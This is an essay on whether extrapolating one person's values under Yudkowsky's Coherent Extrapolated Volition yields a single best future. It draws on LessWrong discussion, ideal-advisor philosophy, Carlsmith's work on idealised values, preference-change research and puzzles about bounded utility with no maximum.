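# Coherent Extrapolated Volition for one person: whether the best future is unique, and what an upper limit on utility changes

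## Extrapolating one person's values, and the question of a single best future

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal people should give an artificial intelligence far more capable than they are. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put it forward in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It should act on those wishes where they agree, rather than on people's literal instructions or its programmers' idea of the good.

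*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) concerns humankind as a whole, but it defines coherence as strong agreement between many individual volitions, each already extrapolated. So there has to be an answer for one person before there can be one for humanity. The question here is whether exactly one future comes out as best when a single person is idealised in the way CEV describes and has a very powerful AI at her service. This is a simplification and not Yudkowsky's plan. He thought an AI that began from separate individual wishes would lock in its programmers' rules for how those wishes interact. But the one-person case excludes conflicts between people, so any remaining problem must come from the extrapolation or from the person's own values.

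### Fred and the boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses A and asks for it, but a friend who wants to help him knows that the diamond is in B. The friend could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Yudkowsky rules out handing over A and seeing no problem because Fred got what he asked for.

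Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. He gives four ways of saying what is wrong with handing over A: Fred would have been happier opening B; he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B; he wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because he guessed wrong; and he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. All four favor box B, which makes the example easy. In other cases they can conflict. For example, a drug might leave a man content with a life he would never have chosen if he had been better informed, and then his happiness and his informed choice would favor different futures.

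Getting from Fred's decision to his volition requires a rule, which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic" and which could more plainly be called an extrapolation procedure. Its inputs are facts about Fred (at best a complete readout of his brain, otherwise an approximate model of his mind) and whatever else the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond. Its output is a reading of Fred's volition, or extrapolated values, meaning the preferences he would have after the idealisation. Yudkowsky describes the steps in between only as "something complicated". He warns that calling a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" does not guarantee that it extrapolates volition, since someone could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. The output depends both on Fred and on the procedure, which somebody has to choose.

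Three clauses of the proposal describe changes to a single person. One of them, "knew more", covers the diamond example. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's idea, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you suppose he would want it if he knew what you know.

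"Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach from what he already knows, given more time. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wants to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thinking, he would see and prefer a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the clause to thinking smarter, as with a brain that has more neurons or more computing power.

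The last of the three, "were more the people we wished we were", matters most and is the hardest to define. Fred now decides to kill a man named Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. An AI that can look inside Fred's mind finds that Fred simply hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a proper ground for killing, and that he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI then extrapolates how Fred would develop. He gives up his belief in celestial beings, but his wish to be free of hatred gets stronger over the years. When the AI reduces the hatred in its extrapolation, the resulting Fred rejects the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

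The procedure settles that case by favoring the desires Fred wants to have over those he doesn't, not by supplying a missing fact about Steve. Arbital lists the same three changes for one individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more "reflectivity", meaning self-knowledge and some degree of self-control. According to the page, self-control raises a further question about which parts of a person ought to control which other parts. The answer seems obvious in Fred's case, but much less so for someone torn between, say, ambition and family.

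The rest of Yudkowsky's formula mostly concerns agreement between people, but some of it also applies to a single person. One clause has people growing up "farther together", since he does not want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. Extrapolating one person's values therefore still requires assuming some company for that person, and the choice of company may affect the result. Under another clause, the procedure first determines whether Fred wants a given desire to count at all, and then what his extrapolated self wants.

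Yudkowsky uses the term "distance" for how far the extrapolation goes from the actual Fred. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the result if someone explained it to him. At a medium distance, where Yudkowsky places the verdict on Steve, Fred would need long education and argument before he found it obvious. At a long distance, he could not understand it at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asking what code he would want a well-meaning AI to run. Fred would need years of study to answer, and by then he might be unrecognisable to his present self. But some of his present wishes already apply. Even though he does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

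### Rankings and numbers

Suppose the procedure has produced Fred's extrapolated values. To ask whether they single out a best future, we need at least a ranking, meaning that for any two futures, Fred either prefers one or finds them exactly equally good. For example, in future X he lives a long life among friends, in Y he lives an equally long life travelling alone, and in Z he dies young. Fred prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z. These preferences form an ordering with X at the top.

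A utility function assigns higher numbers to better futures. To represent only the ranking, any numbers in the right order will work. Three for X, two for Y and one for Z represent Fred's preferences, and so do a thousand, two and one. The larger gap between X and Y in the second list doesn't mean that Fred prefers X more strongly.

The gaps acquire a meaning once Fred chooses under risk. Offer him a choice between Y for certain and a gamble that leads to X with probability *p* and otherwise to Z. If *p* is close to 1 he takes the gamble, and if it is close to 0 he takes Y. Suppose that he is indifferent at *p* = 0.8. The standard theory of choice under risk assumes that a person's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, and then assigns utilities so that the value of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For Fred this gives

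*u*(Y) = 0.8 × *u*(X) + 0.2 × *u*(Z).

If *u*(Z) is 0 and *u*(X) is 1, then *u*(Y) must be 0.8. If Z is instead set at −50 and X at 150, the same equation puts Y at 110. Both scales represent the same preferences for Fred, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. On both, the step from Y up to X is a quarter of the step from Z up to Y. Fred's choices fix everything about the scale except its zero and its unit, so the only changes allowed are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. It therefore makes no sense to call one future twice as good as another until someone has said which future counts as zero, but comparisons between differences make sense on any of these scales.

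Not every set of preferences has a utility function. Arbital's example is a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A utility function that ranked onions above pineapple and pineapple above mushrooms would also have to rank onions above mushrooms, which contradicts his third preference. He also has no best topping, because for each one there is another he prefers. Psychologists can produce such circles on purpose by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. One could still help him by offering all three toppings at once and seeing which he picks, by measuring which he enjoys most, or by explaining the circle to him and asking what he wants done about it, but these procedures may lead to different toppings.

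Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", and that describing people that way introduces some mismatch with how they actually decide. Talking about an extrapolated person's utility therefore assumes that extrapolation has removed much of this mismatch.

### An exchange on LessWrong

Whether extrapolating one person's values leads to a single best future came up in passing in an online argument. XiXiDu, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, posted *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, dated 22 November 2011 on the mirror site GreaterWrong (2011). The post compares a hunter-gatherer, who cares about killing animals and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract problem concerning patterns on a grid. XiXiDu argued that the same hunter might have become a vegetarian mathematician under other circumstances. On this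 view, each set of values is what the person wants given his circumstances, there is no further set that he "really" wants, and learning more replaces his goals rather than uncovering them.

XiXiDu had written that nobody would watch a film he already knew, suggesting that an all-knowing self would have lost many of our wishes. One commenter answered that the idealised self's task is to say what the slower and more ignorant person should want, not what it wants for itself, and that people happily recommend films they have no wish to see again. That seems right, and it answers the film objection. It is a weaker answer to the hunter example, because a mathematician advising his hunting self may still judge by a mathematician's values. Another reply to the hunter example was that if what someone wants depends on many circumstances, the problem is harder, but it does not follow that there is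 no fact to find.

A different commenter used dogs as an analogy. Dogs' values look simple, and with somewhat better technology people could design a blissful virtual world for them. They could make the dogs immortal and cleverer, remove the dominance hierarchy, and perhaps teach them to make art. The commenter admitted that this would not be CEV for dogs, because it lazily applies a human utopia to animals that want to be the alpha and to gorge on raw meat for ever. Still, the dogs probably would not complain. The commenter supposed that there are likewise infinitely many stable utopias that humans would willingly choose and stay content with. The commenter therefore doubted that a person's CEV has to be "one single convergent future", and suggested that perhaps CEV should be a little lazy on purpose.

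One commenter in the thread warned against equating "would not complain afterwards" with "would willingly choose". This is a serious objection here, because the redesigned dogs are hardly the same dogs. Another pointed out that a dog has no wishes about how its wishes should be extrapolated, so that part of Yudkowsky's formula does not apply to dogs. Neither objection affects the claim about human beings, which the dogs were only meant to illustrate. But that claim is about futures people would accept and be content with, and a person can be content with many futures while ranking one above the rest.

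In the reply most relevant to uniqueness, the writer said that CEV should aim for the optimal future, not a "satisficing" one that is merely good enough. The writer then guessed that there is "only one possible optimal future for any individual", unless individual utility has a theoretical upper limit and the AI has sufficiently vast resources.

The premise about optimality has some support from Arbital, which describes CEV as the "literally optimal" thing to do with a superintelligence, provided one trusts oneself to align it perfectly. Yudkowsky was less strict in 2004. He could accept it if different satisfactory definitions of volition led to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard, as long as the result was a nice place to live.

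The commenter gave no argument for the guess about uniqueness. One natural argument treats utility as something that more resources can always increase. If utility has an upper limit and the AI has enough resources to reach it, there may be several ways to do so. Otherwise, perhaps only one use of the resources produces the most utility. The commenter hints at this view in the same comment, saying that humans and dogs would have identical personal CEVs if both simply wanted the greatest well-being for as long as possible.

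The upper limit in the guess must also apply to the utilities that describe choices under risk, so it is a claim about which gambles Fred would take. An upper limit on a bare ranking would mean nothing, because the numbers can always be rescaled to fit under one without changing their order. For example, replacing every utility *u*, from zero upwards, with *u*/(1 + *u*) brings each number below 1 and still gives better futures higher numbers. But it also changes Fred's utilities from 0, 0.8 and 1 to 0, about 0.44 and 0.5. With those utilities he would be more cautious, giving up Y only for a chance of X of about 89 per cent or more, whereas the actual Fred accepts 80 per cent.

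### Three questions inside one guess

The guess runs together three questions, and each can have its own answer.

XiXiDu denied that extrapolation would give Fred a single set of values, but the guess depends on it, since "the" optimal future for Fred has to be optimal by somebody's ranking. Yudkowsky named two ways extrapolation might go wrong. "Spread" is when the extrapolation has several possible or unpredictable results, and "muddle" is when the extrapolated wishes contradict one another. If one procedure turns Fred into a contented fisherman, an equally faithful one turns him into a mathematician, and the two men rank the futures differently, then Fred's best future is not yet defined.

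Even if Fred's values give a single ranking of futures, there may be no best future among those the AI can bring about. A ranking of only three futures, X, Y and Z, has a top. But a very powerful AI could choose among far more futures, perhaps infinitely many, and an infinite ranking need not have a top, just as there is no largest whole number.

If there is a best future, it may not be the only one, because a ranking can contain ties. If Fred had found the life among friends and the life of travel exactly equally good, X and Y would both have been best. Of the three questions, the commenter's exception addresses only this one, whether the best future is unique. With a limit on utility and vast resources, a person could have several best futures, but only if they already have one set of values and some future is best by those values.

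A "no" to each question would also have different consequences for an AI that acts on Fred's behalf. If Fred has no single set of values, the AI or its makers must choose between several versions of him, and his own preferences do not determine which. If there is no best future, then whatever future the AI brings about, it could have brought about one that is better by Fred's values. If several futures are tied for best, the AI can pick any of them without doing worse by Fred's values.

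## Whether extrapolation yields one set of values

### Spread, muddle and distance

Suppose an AI predicts a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. The prediction might be uncertain because the answer depends on a random quantum event, on something already determined that nobody knows, or on a calculation too long for the AI to finish. Yudkowsky says that this uncertainty creates spread, and he lists the three causes together, but they affect uniqueness differently. If the AI only lacks a fact or the computing power, there is still one answer to what you would want. If the cause is real randomness, you might come to want any of several things, and nothing about you today determines which.

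Muddle is a different problem. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but complain indignantly if you didn't. An AI could predict both reactions with certainty and still have no way to please you. Yudkowsky also calls Fred muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty.

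Yudkowsky thinks spread can either rise or fall with distance, as the extrapolation moves further from the actual Fred. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person, so extrapolating his wish to be nicer would remove the uncertainty. But if he is unsure what kind of person to become, that uncertainty may affect hundreds or millions of his later decisions.

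Yudkowsky wanted the AI to become more cautious as spread and muddle rise. Suppose there is an 80 per cent probability that a very distant version of you would attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason you can now understand. He thought this was probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes, but might be a poor reason to fill your life with cheesecake. If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. These precautions are for the case in which Fred has no single set of extrapolated values, which may well be the normal case.

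### Order, conditions and chance

In Yudkowsky's plan, the programmers write a satisfactory first extrapolation procedure. The AI uses it to work out what procedure people would prefer, and the answer may replace the original. This process stops, if it ever does, at a procedure whose output is to keep that same procedure. Yudkowsky calls such endpoints self-consistent attractors. He wrote that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition may lead to different attractors, or may all converge to essentially the same one, but he gave no argument for either possibility. He suggested that the AI could extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of the starting points and endpoints, to see whether one obviously stands out as best. But the AI would need some procedure for extrapolating the philosophers, and their verdict might depend on which one it used.

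Extrapolating one person's values could give different results depending on the order in which the person encounters arguments and experiences, the choice of idealising conditions, and chance. Any one of these can change the result on its own.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, an idealised version of you would value it. The idealised version usually has full information, but its values may still depend on the order in which it learned things. A person who reads a certain novel before having a certain experience may end up with different values from one who had the experience first, even if both eventually learn the same things. The order of events often shapes people's values in ordinary life too. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency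 and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and begin spending your time with libertarians.

A separate question is which conditions the idealised Fred should judge under, including whether he should be calm or emotional and how much weight he should give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. In science, one can answer such questions by checking which habits of reasoning tend to reach the truth. Carlsmith points out that no such check exists here, because on this view Fred's values are whatever the process produces. Calm reflection is the traditional choice, but it isn't neutral. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people may feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, and cites research in which emotional decisions were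 sometimes more consistent than unemotional ones.

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed formally that nobody can learn both how rational a person is and what he prefers just by observing him, without some assumption about how people ought to reason. This is a problem even before any idealizing begins. A man who smokes every day may be a rational man who likes smoking or a weak-willed man who would rather stop. His behavior fits both descriptions, but extrapolating his values would give different results in the two cases.

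Chance can lead Fred to different values even when the procedure and the lessons are the same. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into parallel branches, and Yudkowsky says that different branches of the hunter-gatherer Fred, after years of study, would probably write different AIs. A bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect a choice that shapes the whole future, and so might the random numbers that start the program. Fixing those numbers in advance would make the result repeatable, but other numbers might still have given Fred other values. Running the program with all of them would produce a distribution of Freds, and somebody would then have to decide how to turn it into an answer.

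### The hunter who learns mathematics

XiXiDu's hunter might, in other circumstances, have become a vegetarian mathematician. A few invented numbers can show how the order of his experiences could affect his extrapolated values, and when it would not. Let *w* be the share of his concern that goes to mathematics, currently 0.4. The rest goes to hunting and to becoming chief. The extrapolation gives him two experiences. A winter with a mathematics teacher moves *w* halfway to 1, and a season leading the hunt moves it halfway to 0.

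Teacher first: 0.4 → 0.7 → 0.35

Hunt first: 0.4 → 0.2 → 0.6

The same man has had the same two experiences, and he leans towards hunting in one case and towards mathematics in the other. What happens next depends on how reflection works. Suppose that whenever he reflects, he becomes surer of whichever concern is already larger, according to the rule

new *w* = *w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²).

If he starts at 0.6, three rounds of reflection take him to about 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96. If the starting value is 0.35, they take him to about 0.22, 0.08 and 0.01. One man ends up as a mathematician and the other as a hunter. Both outcomes are stable, and further reflection drives the two men further apart. If an AI offered them a choice between a world full of game and rivals and one full of libraries, they would choose differently.

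Suppose instead that reflection draws Fred towards some underlying balance, and each round moves him halfway to 0.7. The two men start 0.25 apart, and the gap halves each round. After ten rounds it is about 0.0002, and the order of the lessons no longer matters. Mathematicians call a rule that always shrinks differences like this a contraction. Whether extrapolation gives Fred one set of values depends a good deal on whether human reflection resembles this rule or the first one. More information doesn't settle that, since under both rules each man has had all the lessons.

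*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* has an example that favors the first rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. An agent who would naturally cooperate might study game theory and start to betray. XiXiDu asks whether the studying helped the agent reach a goal or deleted one. One reply was that such an agent has confused itself, because if it cared about not harming the other player, game theory gives it no reason to stop.

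Another reply was that many of the goals in the post are means to something else. A mathematician may want to solve a puzzle, or want the status that comes from publishing the solution, and someone could go from feeding their tribe to proving theorems without changing their basic priorities. This is a good reply to part of the example. If the hunter ultimately wants the respect of the people around him, *w* only measures where he expects to get it, and he may be equally happy in either world. But the vegetarian would not eat an animal, while the hunter is proud of killing them, and that looks like a difference in what they want for its own sake.

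### Ideal advisors

Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone proposed building the answer into a machine. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, trace the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered identifying a person's future good with what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of every action open to them. In 1971 John Rawls added that the person should reflect carefully on what it would be like to carry out each plan. In John Harsanyi's 1982 version, the person must have all the relevant facts, reason with the greatest possible care, and be in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

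Accounts of this sort fail in everyday cases if they consider only what the informed self would want for itself. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want, as a LessWrong commenter later did in reply to XiXiDu. Because this makes the informed self an adviser, Rosati (1995) groups Railton's view with those of Rawls and Richard Brandt as "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

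Connie Rosati describes the ambition behind full-information accounts as a bird's-eye view. On these accounts, a person who knew what it would be like to live each of her possible lives would come to want one of them for her actual self, or any of several that tie for best. A tie is harmless at this stage, since it presupposes that she ranks all the lives by one standard. Critics of these accounts doubt that anybody could be in a position to make that ranking.

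The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could judge all the lives open to them, and Muehlhauser and Williamson summarise his case. He claimed that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one life may leave a person unable to live another without bias. For example, someone who remembers supermarkets cannot find out what hunting is like for a man who would starve without it. The most plausible remedy Sobel could find was for the person to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But remembering the hunter's life alongside a great many others may be so unlike living it that she can no longer judge it. The process might also drive her insane. Requiring the idealised person to stay sane may not solve this, because perhaps anyone similar enough to her to speak for her would go mad too.

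Sobel added that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has one idealised self for today and others for later years, and these may give conflicting advice. Picking one of them looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh one self's gains against another's losses. He also worried that an idealised self, accustomed to near perfection, might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might misjudge life after a severe brain injury by comparing it with life before. Murphy (1999) quotes his general point that the limits these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

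One could answer Sobel by making the adviser much less human, since a large enough mind might consider every possible life at once without needing to forget any. Carlsmith imagines "galactic Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galactic Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. When Carlsmith asks whether this is conscious, galactic Joe says that the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galactic Joe tells him that this would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galactic Joe sees something precious that he is missing or has simply turned into an alien that began as Joe Carlsmith. He also points out that one could enlarge a dog's mind in the same way, and few owners would let the resulting mind decide whether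 to put the dog down.

Ideal-advisor theories face a problem whether or not the advisor keeps Fred's limits. If it keeps them, it cannot survey all his possible lives, and there will be several advisors who each know some of them. Without those limits, it may be able to survey every life, but Fred could develop into many different giant minds, and it isn't clear why any of them should speak for him.

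Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that extrapolation will produce many versions of a person, and they propose a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates versions of the person extrapolated from different times and along different paths, then appoints some of them as members, who vote and trade with one another. Nobody has to live every life, so the amnesia problems disappear. Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge that other problems remain. No member can compare her own life with all the others. If most possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random could produce a mostly insane parliament. The members may also still look down on the ordinary person's life.

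A parliament does produce one decision, but the decision depends on the rules for membership and voting. In the example with invented numbers, the path where the teacher comes first leads to a hunter. The hunters win every vote if 60 of 100 members come from that path, and the mathematicians win if only 40 do, but nothing about the man himself determines which parliament is the right one.

Muehlhauser and Williamson would answer that they are proposing a technique to help an AI find out what someone values, not a definition of what is good for a person. A definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while a technique only has to be reasonably accurate. This distinction is fair, and it protects their proposal from some of Sobel's objections. But a technique can only be accurate if there is a correct answer to find. If order and chance really do leave several sets of values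 open to Fred, then there is no single true set for the parliament to approximate, and its rules partly determine the result.

Rosati also questioned whether the fully informed self has any authority over the actual one. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that on Rosati's view, full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although the person may hold ideals about what kind of person to be that conflict with them. Beaulieu replied that a person's ideals can count as part of her motivations. CEV makes a similar allowance by extrapolating what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". This suggests another way to get a single answer, since a person's own wishes may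 determine how to extrapolate her values.

### Whether a person's own wishes can settle the procedure

People have preferences about which preferences to have, which Franklin and colleagues call "meta-preferences". They use a separate term, "preference-change preferences", for preferences about how one's preferences are formed. Someone might want to enjoy opera, for example, but object to acquiring the taste under hypnosis. On this account, the conditions that philosophers put into an idealisation, such as full information and time to ponder, are also meta-preferences. In Yudkowsky's formula, volition is likewise to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".

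A person's current wishes can sometimes settle how to extrapolate her values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists although it contains no falsehoods and no direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and it is unclear whether full information includes reading it. After reading it, she would say that the book had opened her eyes. But she may now firmly want the egoist she would become to have no say in what she values. If the procedure respects that wish, it leaves the novel out, which removes one source of disagreement between possible extrapolations.

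A procedure that follows her wishes can also make distinctions that a general rule would miss. She may want to reject the influence of a speaker fiery enough to convince people of anything, but keep her love of her home town. A rule that discounted any influence that would have worked whatever its content would discount both, since, as Carlsmith notes, people with a different childhood would have loved a different town.

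The approach gives less help when a person's wishes about extrapolation conflict. She may trust calm argument on some days and strong feeling on others. Carlsmith compares telling her to resolve this by the best procedure to telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule. Sometimes the relevant wishes don't exist. The hunter has no opinion on whether his extrapolation should cover geometry before ethics. An infant is an extreme case. Yudkowsky says the idea of growing into an adult human belongs to its genes and its parents and isn't in the infant's mind at six months. Extrapolating the infant's volition alone might turn it into a kind of super-infant.

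A person's desires about their own desires may not deserve priority, even when they are clear. A man might mildly wish that he cared less about football and also love football intensely. Carlsmith asks why the higher-order desire should override the ordinary one when both are just desires. Franklin and colleagues agree that a weak higher-order desire should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. But if the procedure has to weigh the two, somebody must choose the weights, and different weights can lead to different extrapolated values for the same man.

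A person may also be wrong about how to extrapolate himself. Some people would happily lock in their present beliefs and never learn anything that might disturb them. The objection that they wouldn't want this if they understood it better appeals to their idealised wishes, which we can't know without already having a way to idealise them.

Write *F*(*P*) for the procedure that Fred would choose after undergoing procedure *P*. A procedure ratifies itself if *F*(*P*) = *P*, and more than one procedure can do this. Suppose Fred is in the altruist's place, *P* includes the novel and *Q* leaves it out. After *P* he is an egoist who is glad that he read it, so *F*(*P*) = *P*, and after *Q* he is an altruist who is glad that he didn't, so *F*(*Q*) = *Q*. Carlsmith says that self-ratification is "too cheap", because anyone who can brainwash you into caring only about paperclips can probably also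 make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Two procedures could also both fail the test. Suppose Fred would conclude after long solitude that people think best in company, and after long company that they think best alone. Following either procedure would then lead him to prefer the other, so he would have the same kind of muddle about procedures that he could have about bananas.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested extrapolating in small steps, where the actual Fred approves a modest improvement, the improved Fred approves another, and so on. This is close to Yudkowsky's plan for rewriting the first procedure, and it is better than searching for any self-ratifying procedure because it starts from the actual Fred. If Fred is an altruist who doesn't want to read the novel, he probably never reaches the egoist's endpoint, even though that endpoint is just as stable as the other.

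But the result still depends on the first procedure and on which improvements it offers Fred. He might also trust the man he wants to become without trusting the man whom that man would want to become. The commenter thought that the method would quickly lose its value once a few steps had fixed the most obvious and urgent faults, and that the hard questions about which idealisation is best would remain.

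Extrapolation also has no obvious stopping point. Carlsmith considers defining his values as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, provided that another ten copies would endorse each step after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years, or more levels of checking. Any limit could leave a mistake uncorrected that a longer process would catch.

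Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose, and that this choice partly creates her values instead of discovering them. A friend of his was distressed at the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. On this view, Fred might well end up with one set of values, but only because he settled on it, and he could have settled on another without misunderstanding anything.

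Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory of what people should care about, and he expected that they would have to find out "the hard way, by making the decision". He wanted the AI to leave options open and wait where humanity's development isn't yet predictable. The same policy for Fred would avoid choosing his values for him, but the AI would not yet have a best future to aim for.

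### How far the possible selves agree

Nobody has extrapolated a person in the way CEV describes, so the evidence comes from ordinary people whose preferences change. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review much of this evidence in *Constructive Alignment* and argue that people partly construct their preferences through experience and interaction. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Their expressed preferences also vary with the order of survey questions and with whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or name a price. Many people plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one as soon as it becomes available. After making a choice, people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less.

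Some of these effects would probably not survive idealisation. A Fred who saw that the survival rate and the death rate describe the same odds would have no reason to treat them differently, and "knew more" and "thought faster" are meant to remove this sort of error. The effect of choosing is more worrying because, according to research that Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran cite, choices change preferences most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Extrapolation would take Fred into questions far outside his experience, where most of his preferences are likely to be weak. His first tentative answers could then become lasting values, even though he would have answered differently if the questions had come in another order. This evidence makes it more plausible that Fred's final values would depend on the path extrapolation took, but it can't show how large the effect would be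 in a mind much better than ours.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should stop treating people's preferences as a fixed target and attend to how AI systems shape them over time. They want changes in preferences to be coherent, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation, and endorsed by the person on reflection. These standards would rule out some of the worse paths for Fred, but quite different lives could still meet them, perhaps including the hunter's and the mathematician's.

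There are also good reasons to expect a fair amount of convergence. The clearest reasons concern facts. A comment under Muehlhauser and Williamson's article describes how an AI might help a man who is about to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. The AI models how he makes decisions, separates his values from his beliefs, substitutes its own more accurate beliefs, and runs the model again. The man now asks for water. He would do so regardless of the order in which he learned the facts, provided that his values stayed the same.

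It is difficult to separate a person's values from the rest of their mind. Carlsmith contrasts human beings with Clippy, an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips!" written in a particular slot in its design. One could make Clippy far cleverer and check that the slot hadn't changed, but Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. He lists eight cases in which idealizing a person seems to correct a mistake. He thinks only one is a straightforward error about facts, in which a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. In the others, the correction favors some of a person's attitudes over others. For example, a woman enjoys a colleague's failure but wishes she didn't, and the correction favors her wish.

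Knowing how one came by one's values might also make the possible selves more alike. Another of Carlsmith's characters drops a cause she feels passionately about when she learns that her passion comes from a desire to impress a friend. An idealised Fred would know that he loves mathematics only because of the order in which the teacher and the hunt came, and he might discount that love accordingly. This could undo some of the influence of order, but not all of it, because people often keep an attachment after learning that it was an accident; few parents, for example, love their children less on reflecting that they might have had different ones.

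The possible selves may also have much in common at a more abstract level. Kanwal and Tran cite research on basic values, which finds that people in different cultures organise their values around a small set of shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. If whole cultures share these, different versions of one man very likely do too. But this research doesn't suggest that abstract values determine particular choices, such as whether to pursue achievement by hunting or by proving theorems.

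Different extrapolations are most likely to agree about what to avoid. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote their resources to maximising helium or eating bricks, and he thinks he could reasonably prefer the world any of the others would create to the one he would create without further reflection. He suggests that people who find idealisation useful might simply tolerate the remaining vagueness, as they do with the word "bald". Arbital similarly suggests that nearly all of humanity might agree about not being turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings.

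Fred's possible selves would probably agree about a great deal, but they probably wouldn't agree exactly. Exact agreement requires something like the contraction in the hunter's case, and nobody has shown that human reflection works that way. For many purposes, partial agreement would be enough. If the hunter and the mathematician both put a universe of helium last, an AI can safely rule it out. But they could also agree that the world of game and the world of libraries are both wonderful and still disagree about which is better.

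## When a best future exists and when there is only one

Suppose Fred's possible selves have settled their differences and left him with one fixed set of extrapolated values. The AI has to find the future that ranks highest by those values. If there were finitely many futures and Fred could rank them all, at least one would be best. The AI could compare two futures, keep the better one (or either, if they tied), compare that with a third, and continue through the list. The last one kept would be at least as good as all the others. With infinitely many futures, this process would never finish, and there might be no best future to find.

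### Wine that always improves

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock devised in 1983. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, so there is a best time to drink it. Fred has a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Whenever he considers opening it, he would do better to wait another year, but if he always waits, he never drinks it.

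Let *u*(*n*) be the utility of drinking the wine after *n* years. If *u*(*n*) = *n*, there is no best year, because each extra year adds as much as the one before. There can be no best year even if utility has an upper limit. Suppose *u*(*n*) = 1 − 1/*n*. The utility is 0 after one year, 0.5 after two, 0.9 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. It never exceeds 1, but waiting one more year always increases it.

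A commenter under *Trust in Bayes*, a LessWrong post about probability and infinite choices, wrote, "A function can be bounded without having a maximum." The same discussion includes an example with money, for an agent whose utility has an upper bound at one dollar. He can swap 50 cents today for 75 cents tomorrow, then 75 cents for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. Each swap is a gain, but if he accepts them all, he never gets any money.

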